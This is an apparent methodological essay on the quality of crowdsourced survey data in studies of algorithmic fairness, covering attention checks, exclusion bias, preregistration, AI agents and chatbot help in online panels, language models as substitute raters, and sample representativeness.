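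The fall from 7% to 1% slightly overstates how well the trap questions work, because they flag people for saying yes and so directly remove habitual yes-sayers. Sentry has a similar advantage on the written question because it screens people partly on a written answer. The effect of answer order is a fairer test because neither method selects on it directly. Both methods roughly halved it, so they seem to remove careless respondents, but an effect of three or four points remained.

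Prescreening removed nearly three times as many people as the trap questions for about the same improvement. Many of the extra 3,400 people it removed were probably answering well enough, though the survey can't show how many. Researchers who have to pay for every response therefore have a good reason to try trap questions first.

Matching respondents to voter files made the sample worse. Of the people who agreed to give their name and address, 12% said yes to at least 10 questions, a sign of bogus responding, compared with 3% of those who declined. Some bogus respondents also gave details accurate enough to match a real voter, though not necessarily themselves.

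The last row of the table shows that screening can make an estimate less accurate. Trump won by about two points. The unscreened sample had a tie, and every screening method moved the result further from the truth. According to the researchers, the genuine respondents included too many Harris supporters and the bogus respondents mostly said they had voted for Trump, so the two errors cancelled out before screening. In an earlier study that asked about the 2020 election, respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 16 questions favoured Biden by 34 to 51 points, so bogus respondents may name whoever won.

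Bogus answers aren't necessarily random, so researchers can't correct for them by assuming they split fifty-fifty. Removing them can also expose another fault in the sample. Pollsters found this fault because they could compare their figures with an election result, but a researcher who asks whether a bail algorithm is fair has no such result to compare with.

The share of respondents flagged by trap questions was 22 percentage points higher among people who said they were Hispanic than among white respondents. Pew Research Center warns against concluding that Hispanic people answer carelessly. Bogus respondents often claim to be young or Hispanic, perhaps because researchers want more people from those groups or because "Are you Hispanic?" is another question they can say yes to. A study comparing how ethnic groups judge an algorithm could therefore find a difference that bogus respondents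 created.

### When removing people changes little

Some studies have removed a large part of their sample and reached almost the same conclusion. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether AI-generated written explanations help people with charts of how a model makes decisions. In August 2026, 128 Prolific workers rated seven such charts with and without the explanations. 75 workers passed both attention checks and a question about whether they had answered honestly, and the other 41.4% failed at least one of these.

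The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.352 points on a five-point scale in the full sample, and by 0.378 points among the 75 people who passed the attention checks. The effect on trust was 0.256 points in the full sample and 0.278 among those who passed.

Lundgren and Tallberg found the same in a much larger survey. In December 2025, they asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Of these people, 39% failed the check with radio and TikTok, from 28.5% in South Africa to 52.6% in India. In the full sample, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose proposals aimed at safety than those aimed at innovation. Among the 8,631 people who passed, preferences were only slightly stronger.

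This is reassuring about the findings but casts doubt on the checks, because many of the workers who failed must have been giving meaningful answers to the main questions. If the 39% who failed had all been choosing at random, they would have contributed nothing to the 12-point gap, and removing them should have raised it to about 20 points. Likewise, if the workers who failed in the study by Truss and colleagues had rated charts without regard to the text, removing them should have raised the effect on understanding to about 0.60. It rose only to 0.378, and the upper end of the margin of error was 0.48.

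Both studies measured differences, which careless answers shrink. But careless answers can also make a rare opinion look several times more common than it is, as in the 10.6% example. The studies' results therefore don't justify skipping the checks in a survey that reports what share of people call something fair.

Lundgren and Tallberg also put each feature in the first position on the screen as often as in the second. People chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, which suggests that some weren't weighing the two very carefully, but the balanced order kept this habit from favouring either safety or innovation. In a fairness survey that always shows demographic parity first, the same habit could inflate support for demographic parity.

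### A check that almost everyone failed

In the studies above, many people failed an attention check without ruining the main result. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme case. Prolific workers predicted whether students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. Each worker judged 15 students, first without help and then after seeing an AI system's suggestion, which for most workers came with an explanation.

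In the second round of the study, the researchers added two attention checks. One was an ordinary questionnaire item at the end with an instruction to select a particular answer, and 8.7% of workers failed it. The other was an instruction, placed in one of the AI system's explanations, to choose the wrong prediction. Of the workers who passed the ordinary check, 87% failed this one.

Workers' predictions were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI system's suggestion, not far below the accuracy of people who had done the task in a laboratory, although the researchers had first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously. First predictions made in under two seconds were about as accurate as those that took more than 20 seconds, so a minimum response time would have excluded answers that were just as good. However, people may have decided easy cases more quickly.

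Workers' fastest answers after seeing the AI system's suggestion were the most accurate, at 75.1%. This doesn't show that they made an effort, because the system was right about 73% of the time and a worker could do about as well by accepting every suggestion unread. The accuracy of their first predictions, made before they saw the suggestion, is better evidence of effort.

The 87% who missed the instruction had little reason to read the explanation that contained it. Every worker had already made the correct prediction for that student, and the AI system agreed. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the check too well to measure whether people took the task seriously, although it did show that most people don't read every explanation.

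The parole study, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, used a similar check, but all 48 participants passed. Some cases looked like ordinary parole candidates, except that an instruction about how to respond replaced the candidate's details. The results probably differed because participants couldn't decide such a case without noticing that the details were missing, whereas the workers predicting graduation could ignore the explanation and lose nothing.

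This suggests putting the attention check in a fairness survey inside the text raters must read to answer. If the question is about a hiring rule, an instruction inside the rule's description tests whether the rater read the description, while one in the demographic questions at the end tests whether she was still paying attention by then. Neither shows that she understood the rule, and people who misunderstand a fairness rule sometimes approve of it more.

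### The 109 people who finished and didn't count

Exclusion rules can also determine whose opinions a study reports. For example, Tong and colleagues collected fairness ratings in their cancer study but excluded most of the people who gave them.

Each of the survey's 28 questions paired one of seven statements about how accurately separate models detected cancer in Race A and Race B with one of four statements about how much data came from each race. Participants then rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). One system gave both races the accuracy of the better model, one gave both the average accuracy of the two models, and one kept the gap in accuracy.

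When the separate models were ten points apart, the system that kept the gap had the highest average rating. Its lead over the system set at the average was statistically significant. Its lead over the system that gave everyone the higher accuracy was less certain, meeting only a loose standard (*p* < 0.1) in three of the four comparisons.

Participants' preferences also depended on information about the data. If the race with more data also had the more accurate model, participants showed no detectable preference among the three systems. If the race with more data had the less accurate model, they mostly preferred to keep the gap, presumably because a shortage of data couldn't explain it.

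These results come from 85 people. In the winter of 2023–24, 380 people began the survey, and 186 of them gave up before the end. They came from a university and LinkedIn rather than a crowd platform, and the researchers offered them a raffle for gift cards. A raffle gives people little reason to fake their way through a survey, but also little reason to finish one. That left 194 finishers, and the researchers removed 109 of them under three rules:

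- They took less than nine minutes, or about 19 seconds per question.
- They gave nearly the same score to everything, with a standard deviation below 0.3.
- They contradicted themselves on two repeated questions. Each had three systems to rate, so there were six pairs of ratings, and anyone whose ratings differed by more than 1.5 points on average failed.

Someone who clicked at random would fail the contradiction rule about 85% of the time, since two random choices on a seven-point scale differ by about 2.3 points on average. Someone who clicked 4 throughout would pass it, so the researchers needed the second rule.

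But the rule can exclude a careful participant who can't decide whether equal accuracy matters more than keeping each group's natural performance. She might rate the three systems 6, 5 and 3 when she leans towards equality, and 4, 3 and 5 when she leans the other way, so every rating moves by two points. If her leaning is a coin toss each time, she has a one-in-four chance of changing her mind on both repeated questions, which would make her average difference 2 and exclude her. Her indecision is reasonable, since researchers disagree on the question too.

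Removing people like her makes the participants look more decided than they were. It could also change which system gets the higher average rating. As an invented example, suppose the 85 rated the system that keeps the gap at 5.0 and the one with high accuracy for everyone at 4.6, while the 109 rated them at 4.5 and 5.0. Among all 194 finishers, the averages would be about 4.7 and 4.8, and the conclusion would reverse. But if the 109 mostly clicked at random, including them would only have obscured a real preference. Readers can't tell which possibility is closer to the truth, because Tong and colleagues don't report how many people each rule removed or how the 109 answered.

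The researchers had reasonable grounds for being strict, because the survey was repetitive and someone who lost interest halfway could have produced many worthless ratings. But a rule that removes 56% of the people who finished needs more justification than one that removes 5%. The repeated questions would have been a safer check if the researchers had chosen ones that nearly everybody finds easy. In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, people gave their usual answer to easy pairs about 99% of the time, so contradicting oneself on an easy pair would have been a much better sign of carelessness than doing so on a hard one.

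### Excluding people after the treatment

Everyone in the cancer study answered the same questions, so the exclusions affected only whose views it reported. In an experiment that shows different things to different groups, exclusions can create a false difference between the groups.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people judge an algorithm more harshly when they see its error rates in a chart instead of a sentence. She randomly assigns 100 raters to each version. The format makes no difference. In both groups, 60 raters give the algorithm a 4 and 40 give it a 6, so both averages are 4.8.

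After the rating, she asks a question about the error rates and removes everyone who gets it wrong. All 100 people who read the sentence answer correctly. In the chart group, the 40 who gave a 6 misread the chart and fail. The sentence group's average rating is still 4.8, but the chart group's is now 4.0, so she reports that charts make an algorithm seem less fair.

Removing people who fail a check shifts a group's average by the share removed times the difference between the averages of those kept and those removed, here 0.4 × (4 − 6) = −0.8. This error is small if few people fail. Lima and colleagues also placed one of their checks at the end of their hiring and bail experiments, but they lost only seven of 1,200 people, too few to explain the differences they found.

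Similar failure rates in both groups don't guarantee a fair comparison either. Suppose 40 people who read the sentence also fail, but all of them gave a 4. Excluding them would leave 20 ratings of 4 and 40 of 6, which average 5.3. The failure rates would be identical, but the false difference would grow to 1.3 points.

Jacob Montgomery, Brendan Nyhan and Michelle Torres warned political scientists about this kind of bias in 2018. Peter Aronow, Jonathon Baron and Lauren Pinson made the same point in 2019 about dropping people who fail a manipulation check, a question that tests whether they noticed what the experiment varied.

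In an experiment by Jeboda and colleagues, white Americans discussed immigrants from Latin America with a chatbot. Depending on the condition, the chatbot argued that everyone shares one American identity, that immigrants can be both American and Latin American, or that the two groups are separate. In a control condition, it talked about technology. The researchers then asked participants what the chatbot had mostly talked about, and had planned to exclude anyone who got this wrong.

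| Condition | Failed the question about the conversation |
|---|---|
| One shared identity | 65.2% |
| Dual identity | 25.4% |
| Separate identities | 8.2% |
| Control | 2% |

Carelessness can't explain this pattern, since the study assigned people to conditions at random and nobody failed both of its ordinary attention checks. The chatbot didn't cause it either. Two people who didn't know the conditions read the conversations and judged that the chatbot had followed its instructions in 97.6% of those about a shared identity. Participants had trouble telling "we are all Americans" from "they are Americans too", and nearly a third of those in the shared-identity condition picked the description of dual identity.

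The researchers accepted either answer in that condition, which reduced its failure rate to 34.8%. They explained the change and also reported the results under the original rule. Their main comparison was still between a condition that had lost about a third of its participants and a control group that had lost almost none.

Participants in the shared-identity condition scored 3.85 out of 7 on willingness to act on behalf of immigrants, compared with 3.45 in the control group. Including the people removed from the shared-identity condition would erase this difference if they had averaged about 2.7. That is far below 3.85, so exclusion alone probably didn't produce the whole effect. But the effect was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.032), and a much smaller gap between those kept and those removed might have been enough to make it non-significant.

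Researchers have a sensible reason to exclude people who didn't understand a chart, since they can't show how it affects judgement and keeping them dilutes the result. But the diluted result still measures the effect of showing people the chart, and a company that publishes such a chart will have some readers who understand it and some who don't. After excluding those who didn't, the researcher is comparing people who understood a chart with people who understood a sentence, and the two groups may be different sorts of people.

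### Setting the rules in advance

The easiest way to avoid this bias is to put the attention check before the treatment, as Lundgren and Tallberg did. Their participants answered the question about news sources before seeing any proposals, so the proposals couldn't affect who passed. Trap questions and basic reading tests can also come early.

A comprehension check on a fairness rule has to come after people have seen the rule. One solution is to give everyone the same practice rule first, test them on it, and then assign them to different versions. Another is to explain the real rule again to anyone who gets it wrong and let them continue. If a study requires a correct answer before people can go on, some will give up, and the researcher should compare how many did so in each condition, because dropout can bring back the same bias.

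Researchers also need to set their exclusion rules before they see the answers. Five optional rules give 32 possible versions of the same data, and even an honest researcher can end up with a convenient one, because a time limit of nine minutes can seem more sensible than eight once she has seen how it changes the result. Preregistration prevents this by putting the rules and the planned analysis on a dated public record before data collection begins. A preregistered rule can still be a bad one. Jeboda and colleagues had preregistered theirs, and following it would have removed 65% of one group. But because the original plan was public, readers can see what changed and judge the reasons.

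Reporting results both with and without exclusions is the most useful habit. Truss and colleagues preregistered a main analysis of all 128 people and a repeat with only those who passed every check. When the two results agree, as they did there, readers needn't worry much about which is better. When they disagree, the people who failed deserve a closer look, because they may have clicked at random or found the question hard.

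Readers need to know how many people each rule removed in each condition, and how those people answered. In the cancer study, a short table would have shown whether the 109 finishers were mostly people who rushed through 28 questions or people who couldn't settle on an answer.

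## Whether a person gave the answer

Attention checks work less well against a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, than against a careless person. An answer in a fairness survey may not come from the person the researcher thinks she asked, and this can happen in four ways:

- An AI agent, which is software that works through a website without a person guiding each step, completes the whole survey.
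- A real worker asks a chatbot for some of the answers.
- A real person answers but lies about who or where they are.
- The researcher asks a language model to play the part of the raters.

A worker who consults a chatbot may still agree with the answer they submit, but a rating from an AI agent isn't any person's opinion. Someone in India who claims to live in Ohio gives a real opinion, but the researcher counts it as an American's. A researcher who deliberately collects ratings from a model at least knows where they came from and can compare them with people's ratings.

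### Agents that could take surveys and agents that do

In November 2025, Westwood reported in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that an AI respondent had passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Prolific accepts that figure and tells researchers that attention checks don't protect against AI. But Westwood ran his agent on his own questions and didn't try to open and maintain an account on a platform, so the experiment doesn't show how many agents are taking other people's surveys.

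The first claim to have found bots on Prolific didn't hold up. In *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?*, Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues (2026) looked at 39 Prolific participants in a reaction-time experiment and thought several had suspiciously machine-like timings. Chetverikov (2026) replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* that unusual timings don't imply that a participant is a bot. The original team conceded this in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, but kept their warning and published videos of bots completing three such experiments.

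Westwood and Samuel Frederick had meanwhile answered the first letter with their own, whose title calls AI contamination of surveys "real and substantial." They audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI use. They also projected that AI help in 4.4% of responses could inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. An effect that large would require more than half of those responses to change in the same direction.

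Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object to both papers. They argue that completing one survey is much easier for an agent than surviving on a platform that tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code and that the later letter didn't include its questionnaire or sampling method, so nobody can tell whether the letter's rate reflects AI or the way its authors looked for it. They disclose that one of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that had published Westwood rejected the reply.

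Two of the same authors then helped to count agents directly. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11–16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in no more than 1% from any other platform. The agents on Mechanical Turk looked more like scripted bots than language models.

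Prolific paid for this study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector correctly classified all 125 test surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. That is a good result, but the team tried only five AI systems. Westwood, who had turned down an invitation to join the study, pointed out that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it.

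Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), who had no declared stake in a platform, reported higher numbers in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried twelve detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people almost never failed, then gave those tests to respondents from seven platforms.

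| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

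These figures probably overstate the number of agents. A person at home who looks something up or pastes in text can fail a test that nobody failed when a research assistant was in the room. The samples are also small. Prolific's 6% is 12 people, which isn't statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate. But Gordon's team recruited people with high approval ratings, so its figures may be too low for samples that aren't filtered this way. Both studies support the view that fully automated respondents are rare on Prolific. It is still unclear whether they are rare on the marketplaces and commercial panels, so a researcher who buys a sample there should run her own tests.

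An expert who knew all the tests in advance did build an agent that passed the ones it attempted. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, while the survey paid $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, argue that this cost currently protects surveys, but only weakly, because AI agents keep getting cheaper. They expect platforms to turn to video and biometric checks. These would put off undocumented workers, political minorities and anyone else with a reason to avoid being on a register. They may be among the people whose views a researcher most needs in a survey about bail or policing algorithms.

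Zhang and colleagues also asked everyone how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Respondents who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The researchers take this as evidence that AI responses can distort moral ratings. They may be right, but people who use AI to complete surveys presumably find it more acceptable than others do. If the flagged respondents included such people, removing them also removed a sincere minority opinion.

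### One submission in a hundred

Workers who ask a chatbot for help are harder to count, because a real person is moving the mouse. Most estimates rely on what workers admit or on software that infers chatbot use from their typing. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found a way to observe it directly in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*.

The researchers started with people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories to an earlier study. They also asked these people for their Prolific records, and 408 supplied usable ones, covering 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026. In 12,564 of these submissions, the worker had sent ChatGPT messages while the study was open. The researchers used a language model to classify those conversations, and it judged that ChatGPT had supplied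 at least part of an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total, with no detectable rise over the three years.

The top 5% of workers (21 people) accounted for 64.1% of the affected submissions. Without them, the rate falls to 0.40%. But 68% of the 408 workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, which is less surprising given that they averaged about 1,750 submissions each.

The team also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers without selecting for ChatGPT use. Of those asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Others saw lists of statements and reported only how many were true, so they didn't have to reveal which ones. This method gave an estimate of 14%, which was not significantly different. About 63% of the workers surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If these weekly users behaved like the 408, at least 43% of the whole group should have said yes. Some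 may have forgotten using AI once years ago, and the 408 may have been more active on Prolific, but the gap is a reason to distrust estimates based on self-reports.

Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the affected submissions, compared with 99.7% of the rest. In 60 of the affected cases with a payment decision, the study's instructions had explicitly prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all 60. Approval rates, which many fairness studies use to filter workers, are therefore almost useless for identifying workers who use chatbots.

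Of the affected submissions, 55.1% contained AI help with a subjective or personal answer, such as an attitude or an evaluation, and 52.6% contained help with a choice, a rating or some other bounded answer. A fairness rating is both subjective and bounded. Prolific's detector for chatbot help examines only open-ended text. Since 57.5% of affected submissions included free-form help, the other 42.5% contained no AI-written text for it to detect. Disabling copy and paste, as Lima and colleagues did, doesn't help much either, because someone who has asked a chatbot for a number from 0 to 6 can click that number without pasting anything.

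A rate of 1%, though, would barely change an average. A hiring experiment with 600 raters would include about six affected submissions. If ChatGPT had moved all six ratings by three points in the same direction, the overall average would move by 0.03, while the smallest effect of the algorithm's rule in Lima and colleagues' hiring experiment was 0.55. The same rate matters more for a finding that 2% of people hold a surprising view, because affected submissions could account for half of that 2%.

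The 1% figure comes from one platform and one chatbot. About three-quarters of the 408 used another AI service more than once a month, so the true rate could be higher. Selecting weekly ChatGPT users biases the figure upward. But all 408 were volunteers, and people who make a living by feeding surveys to a chatbot seem unlikely to share the evidence with a researcher. Sehgal and colleagues could see that ChatGPT had offered workers something to use, but not what the workers submitted.

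Other studies report far more AI help, but mostly in tasks that encourage it. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, monitored keystrokes in three Prolific studies with 928 participants and flagged about 9%. They estimated that if 10% of participants had AI help, a true effect of 0.40 standard deviations would shrink to 0.36, as you would expect if the assisted answers carried no information. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found rates from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, in surveys with 250 people in total. Most fairness ratings need only a click, for example on a seven-point scale, and rates measured on written answers are a poor guide to how often people get help with such ratings.

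### What a guarantee of human respondents covers

Since March 2026, Prolific has advertised a "100% Human Guarantee." Under the terms in Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, a researcher gets credit worth double the cost of any submission that Prolific's bot check flags as low in authenticity. To qualify, she must turn the check on and use one of four survey tools. If the check misses an agent that she detects another way, she gets no credit.

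The "100% human" guarantee also doesn't cover people who use chatbots to answer. Prolific's separate check for chatbot use is limited to free text, and Prolific doesn't accept its results as grounds for a claim. This is reasonable, since a worker who uses ChatGPT is still human, but it means the guarantee doesn't promise that every rating is a person's own judgement.

### Real people in the wrong place

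Many survey responses that look automated come from people. In 2022 two psychologists, Webb and Tangney, reported that less than 3% of the responses in their Mechanical Turk sample came from humans. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Leib Litman and his colleagues investigated suspicious accounts on the platform between 2018 and 2023. They showed respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal. Among respondents with a record of poor data, 96% gave the Indian names. Litman's team then held video interviews with people whose surveys had looked automated, and also found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale.

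Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which sells protection against such respondents, so he has an interest in the problem being solvable and caused by people. Still, a video interview is strong evidence that a respondent is a person.

Unlike a bot, a respondent in Chennai may have thought carefully about an algorithm that recommends bail in Florida, and his view might be worth hearing. But he may know little about American bail or about which groups Americans would call marginalized, and if his English is poor he may misread the rule. The researcher will then report his answer as a US adult's opinion. Attention checks won't catch him if he is paying attention. Checking identity documents, as Prolific does, should help more, though a check at sign-up can't on its own show who is using the account a year later.

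### Language models as substitute raters

Some researchers now skip recruitment and ask a language model to answer as if it were a sample of people, often by giving it a series of invented profiles ("You are a 45-year-old nurse from Texas"). This is cheap and requires no attention checks. Its usefulness depends on how closely the model's answers match people's, and there is little direct evidence on this for judgements about the fairness of AI systems. The closest studies are about fair shares and moral character.

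Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, used a task much like the pirates' treasure experiment, where people accept their share or swap it. In their data, 150 people had each answered ten questions, and they gave seven models the same questions in the same order. The models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55% and 67% of the time. Larger and newer models did no better. Phi-4, a small model, matched people most often, and GPT-5.6-Terra matched them 61% of the time.

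Most of the questions had two possible answers, so 55% is close to chance. But people don't always agree with their own earlier answers, so perfect agreement isn't a sensible target. A fairer test is whether the model picks the answer that most people give. Phi-4 did so on 82% of questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 60%.

The models agreed with people most when a share was obviously too small or very generous, where people also agreed with each other. They were stricter than people about shares that left someone envious, and they almost never accepted a swap that would leave them worse off and help another pirate, though people sometimes did. Han and colleagues also trained two models on the human answers. These models improved mainly by giving the most common answer more often, so they still didn't reproduce the disagreement among people.

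A model's average moral ratings can correlate strongly with people's even when the model barely distinguishes between two of the actions it is rating. In Wu and Dreher (2026), *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, five models and 125 people rated the character of a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at between 0.90 and 0.95, but each correlation is based on only four averages. Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.92 while rating silence and going to the press almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08.

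The models' ratings of the doctor's motives also differed from people's. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud as no keener to help others than one who kept quiet (a difference of −0.01 on a six-point scale) and somewhat more hostile to colleagues. Every model rated the whistleblower as keener to help others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. A researcher who used these models to find out why people consider an algorithm fair might therefore get the wrong reasons even if the average rating was right.

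Models are especially poor at reproducing the spread of human opinion. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and two models rated the fairness of someone who says that, of a man and a woman who both performed surgery, the man is more likely to be a doctor. Both models disapproved, as people did, but Claude gave the lowest possible score in most of its responses. According to *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), models consistently overestimate the share of a subgroup that holds its most common opinion. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models choosing who should receive a kidney are more deterministic than people and show less indecision.

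*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) seems to find the opposite, that models exaggerate the differences between groups. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among real Americans, but 60–69% among simulated ones. The two findings are compatible, because the share that politics explains depends on how much people with the same politics disagree. If the variance between political groups is 1 and the variance within them is 9, politics explains 10%. If the variance within groups falls to 0.6, politics explains 62%, even though the groups are no further apart. A model that makes all conservatives answer alike will therefore caricature them even if their average answer stays the same.

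So a researcher needs to know whether a model matches only people's average rating or also the spread of their ratings. Suppose half of 100 raters give a hiring rule a 1 on the 0-to-6 scale and half give it a 5, and a model gives it a 3 a hundred times. Both averages are 3, but the people are sharply divided about the rule, while the model's answers suggest that nobody minds it much. Generating 10,000 more answers would make the model's average more precise without revealing the division.

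Even a match on the whole distribution would hold only for the questions she tested. If she compares a model with a well-known bail survey from 2018, the results may have been in its training data, so its success would be little evidence of how well it would do on a rule that nobody has studied. She would learn more by testing the model on a new question that she had already put to a few hundred people, and checking each group separately.

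Model predictions are good enough for some uses, such as trying out a questionnaire or choosing which three versions of a vignette to pay for. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites work in which models predicted the effects of survey experiments about as well as human forecasters did. Using a model to decide how many raters to recruit is riskier, because models often exaggerate effects. Wu and Dreher cite earlier work that found this across 156 experiments. A researcher who expected an effect twice its true size would recruit about a quarter of the people she needed.

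One purpose of fairness surveys is to consult the people affected by a system. Even a very accurate model can't do this, because a company that correctly predicts its applicants' opinions without asking any of them hasn't consulted them.

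## Whose judgement the average reports

A company that consults people has to choose whom to ask. For a hiring algorithm, it could ask the adult public, the applicants whom the algorithm scores, or experts such as recruiters and employment lawyers. A crowd survey reaches a few hundred people who were looking for paid surveys that day. Their average rating describes other people's views only if those people think about fairness in much the same way.

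### Size, quotas and weights

Recruiting more crowd workers doesn't make them more like the public. Suppose a county has 100,000 adults, and 40% of them consider a bail algorithm fair. People who enjoy computers are more likely both to join a survey platform and to trust the algorithm, so 3% of its supporters have joined and only 2% of its opponents. The platform then has 1,200 supporters and 1,200 opponents. A researcher who surveys 100 members will find support near 50%, and if she surveys all 2,400 she will find exactly 50%. The larger sample makes her more certain of a figure that is ten points too high. A random sample of 400 adults from the whole county would usually come within five points of the true 40%.

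In *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, Gallup researchers Raynes and Marlar (2026) list unknown selection probabilities as a feature of opt-in samples, meaning that the researcher doesn't know how likely each person was to end up in the sample. Suppose a policy has 40,000 supporters and 60,000 opponents, and a sample includes 3% of the supporters and 2% of the opponents. The sample would contain 1,200 of each. If the researcher knew those probabilities, she could count each supporter as 1/0.03 people and each opponent as 1/0.02, and recover the original totals. Random samples have a milder version of this problem, because some of the people invited refuse to answer.

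Quotas and weighting are substitutes for the missing probabilities. With a quota, the researcher might stop admitting graduates once she has enough. With weighting, she counts some people's answers more than others'. If graduates make up 60% of her sample but 30% of the public, she gives each graduate a weight of 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 1.75. Suppose 60% of the graduates and 40% of the others call a rule fair. The unweighted result is 52% and the weighted one 46%. Weighting makes the result somewhat less precise, since 1,000 ratings with these weights give about the same precision as 730 equally weighted ones.

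Both methods assume that non-graduates on the platform think like non-graduates who never joined it. If only 30% of non-graduates in the general public consider the rule fair, true support is 39%, and the weighted result is still seven points too high. Quotas may also encourage bogus respondents to claim to be young or Hispanic.

### Crowds compared with random samples

Research on online privacy and security includes two direct comparisons of crowd workers with the public. *How Well Do My Results Generalize?* (Redmiles, Kross and Mazurek, 2019) compared answers from 480 Mechanical Turk workers, 428 members of a commercial panel with quotas, and 3,000 people reached by dialling random telephone numbers. The crowd workers' answers were slightly closer to the public's than the panel's were, although the panel nearly matched the census on age, race, gender and income. The panel did better only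 for people aged 50 or over and people with no more than a high-school diploma. Weighting the crowd workers by demographics didn't significantly improve the match. Redmiles and colleagues suspected that the remaining differences came from factors the weights didn't cover, such as internet skill.

Five years later, Mechanical Turk did much worse. In February 2022, Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, put 30 questions from a Pew Research Center survey to 800 Mechanical Turk workers and two Prolific samples of 800 each. Pew had asked a random sample of 4,272 adults the same questions in 2019. Tang and colleagues measured the distance between two sets of answers by adding up the differences between the shares choosing each answer and halving the total. On one factual question, 62.6% of the public answered correctly, 9.3% answered incorrectly and 28.2% weren't sure. In one of the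 Prolific samples, the figures were 86.6%, 2.8% and 10.6%. The distance is 0.24, so about a quarter of the Prolific sample would have had to answer differently to match the public.

| Type of question | Mechanical Turk | Mechanical Turk, cleaned and weighted | Prolific's "representative" sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, mostly use of social media | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Experiences | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
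| Knowledge | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Perceptions, such as trust in companies | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Beliefs about what rights people should have | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| All 30 questions | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Fairness ratings are most like the belief questions, on which Prolific's members came close to the public. That is encouraging, but the comparison used only four yes-or-no questions. The distance measure also ignores how far apart two answers are, so on a seven-point scale it would treat a move from 1 to 2 the same as a move from 1 to 7. Prolific's members knew much more than the public, which could affect their fairness ratings, since people who understand a rule sometimes like it less.

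The replication also shows how weighting can fail. On the knowledge questions, the distance between Prolific's graduates and American graduates in general was 0.13, but the distance between its members with no more than a high-school education and Americans with the same education was 0.27. Members over 50 were also further from their age group than members under 30 were from theirs. A researcher who gives extra weight to older and less educated members is therefore relying on the people who least resemble the groups they represent. Prolific's representative option, which balances age, sex and ethnicity, cost $2,784 instead of $1,600 and reduced the average distance only from 0.14 to 0.13.

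Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) compared three opt-in samples with three probability-based panels, with 29,937 adults in all. The opt-in samples' average error was twice as large across 28 variables, such as voting and health, that could be checked against reliable government figures, but no such figures exist for fairness ratings.

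The most relevant newer comparison comes from 2024, when the Sentience Institute ran its survey of attitudes to AI with a nationally representative sample and also on Prolific. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but it was more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI. Its members saw less risk in AI and had less moral concern for AI systems, even after the researchers controlled for demographics. People who see little risk in AI may well rate algorithms leniently, but liberals tend to rate bail algorithms harshly, so it is hard to say whether a Prolific average is too lenient or too harsh.

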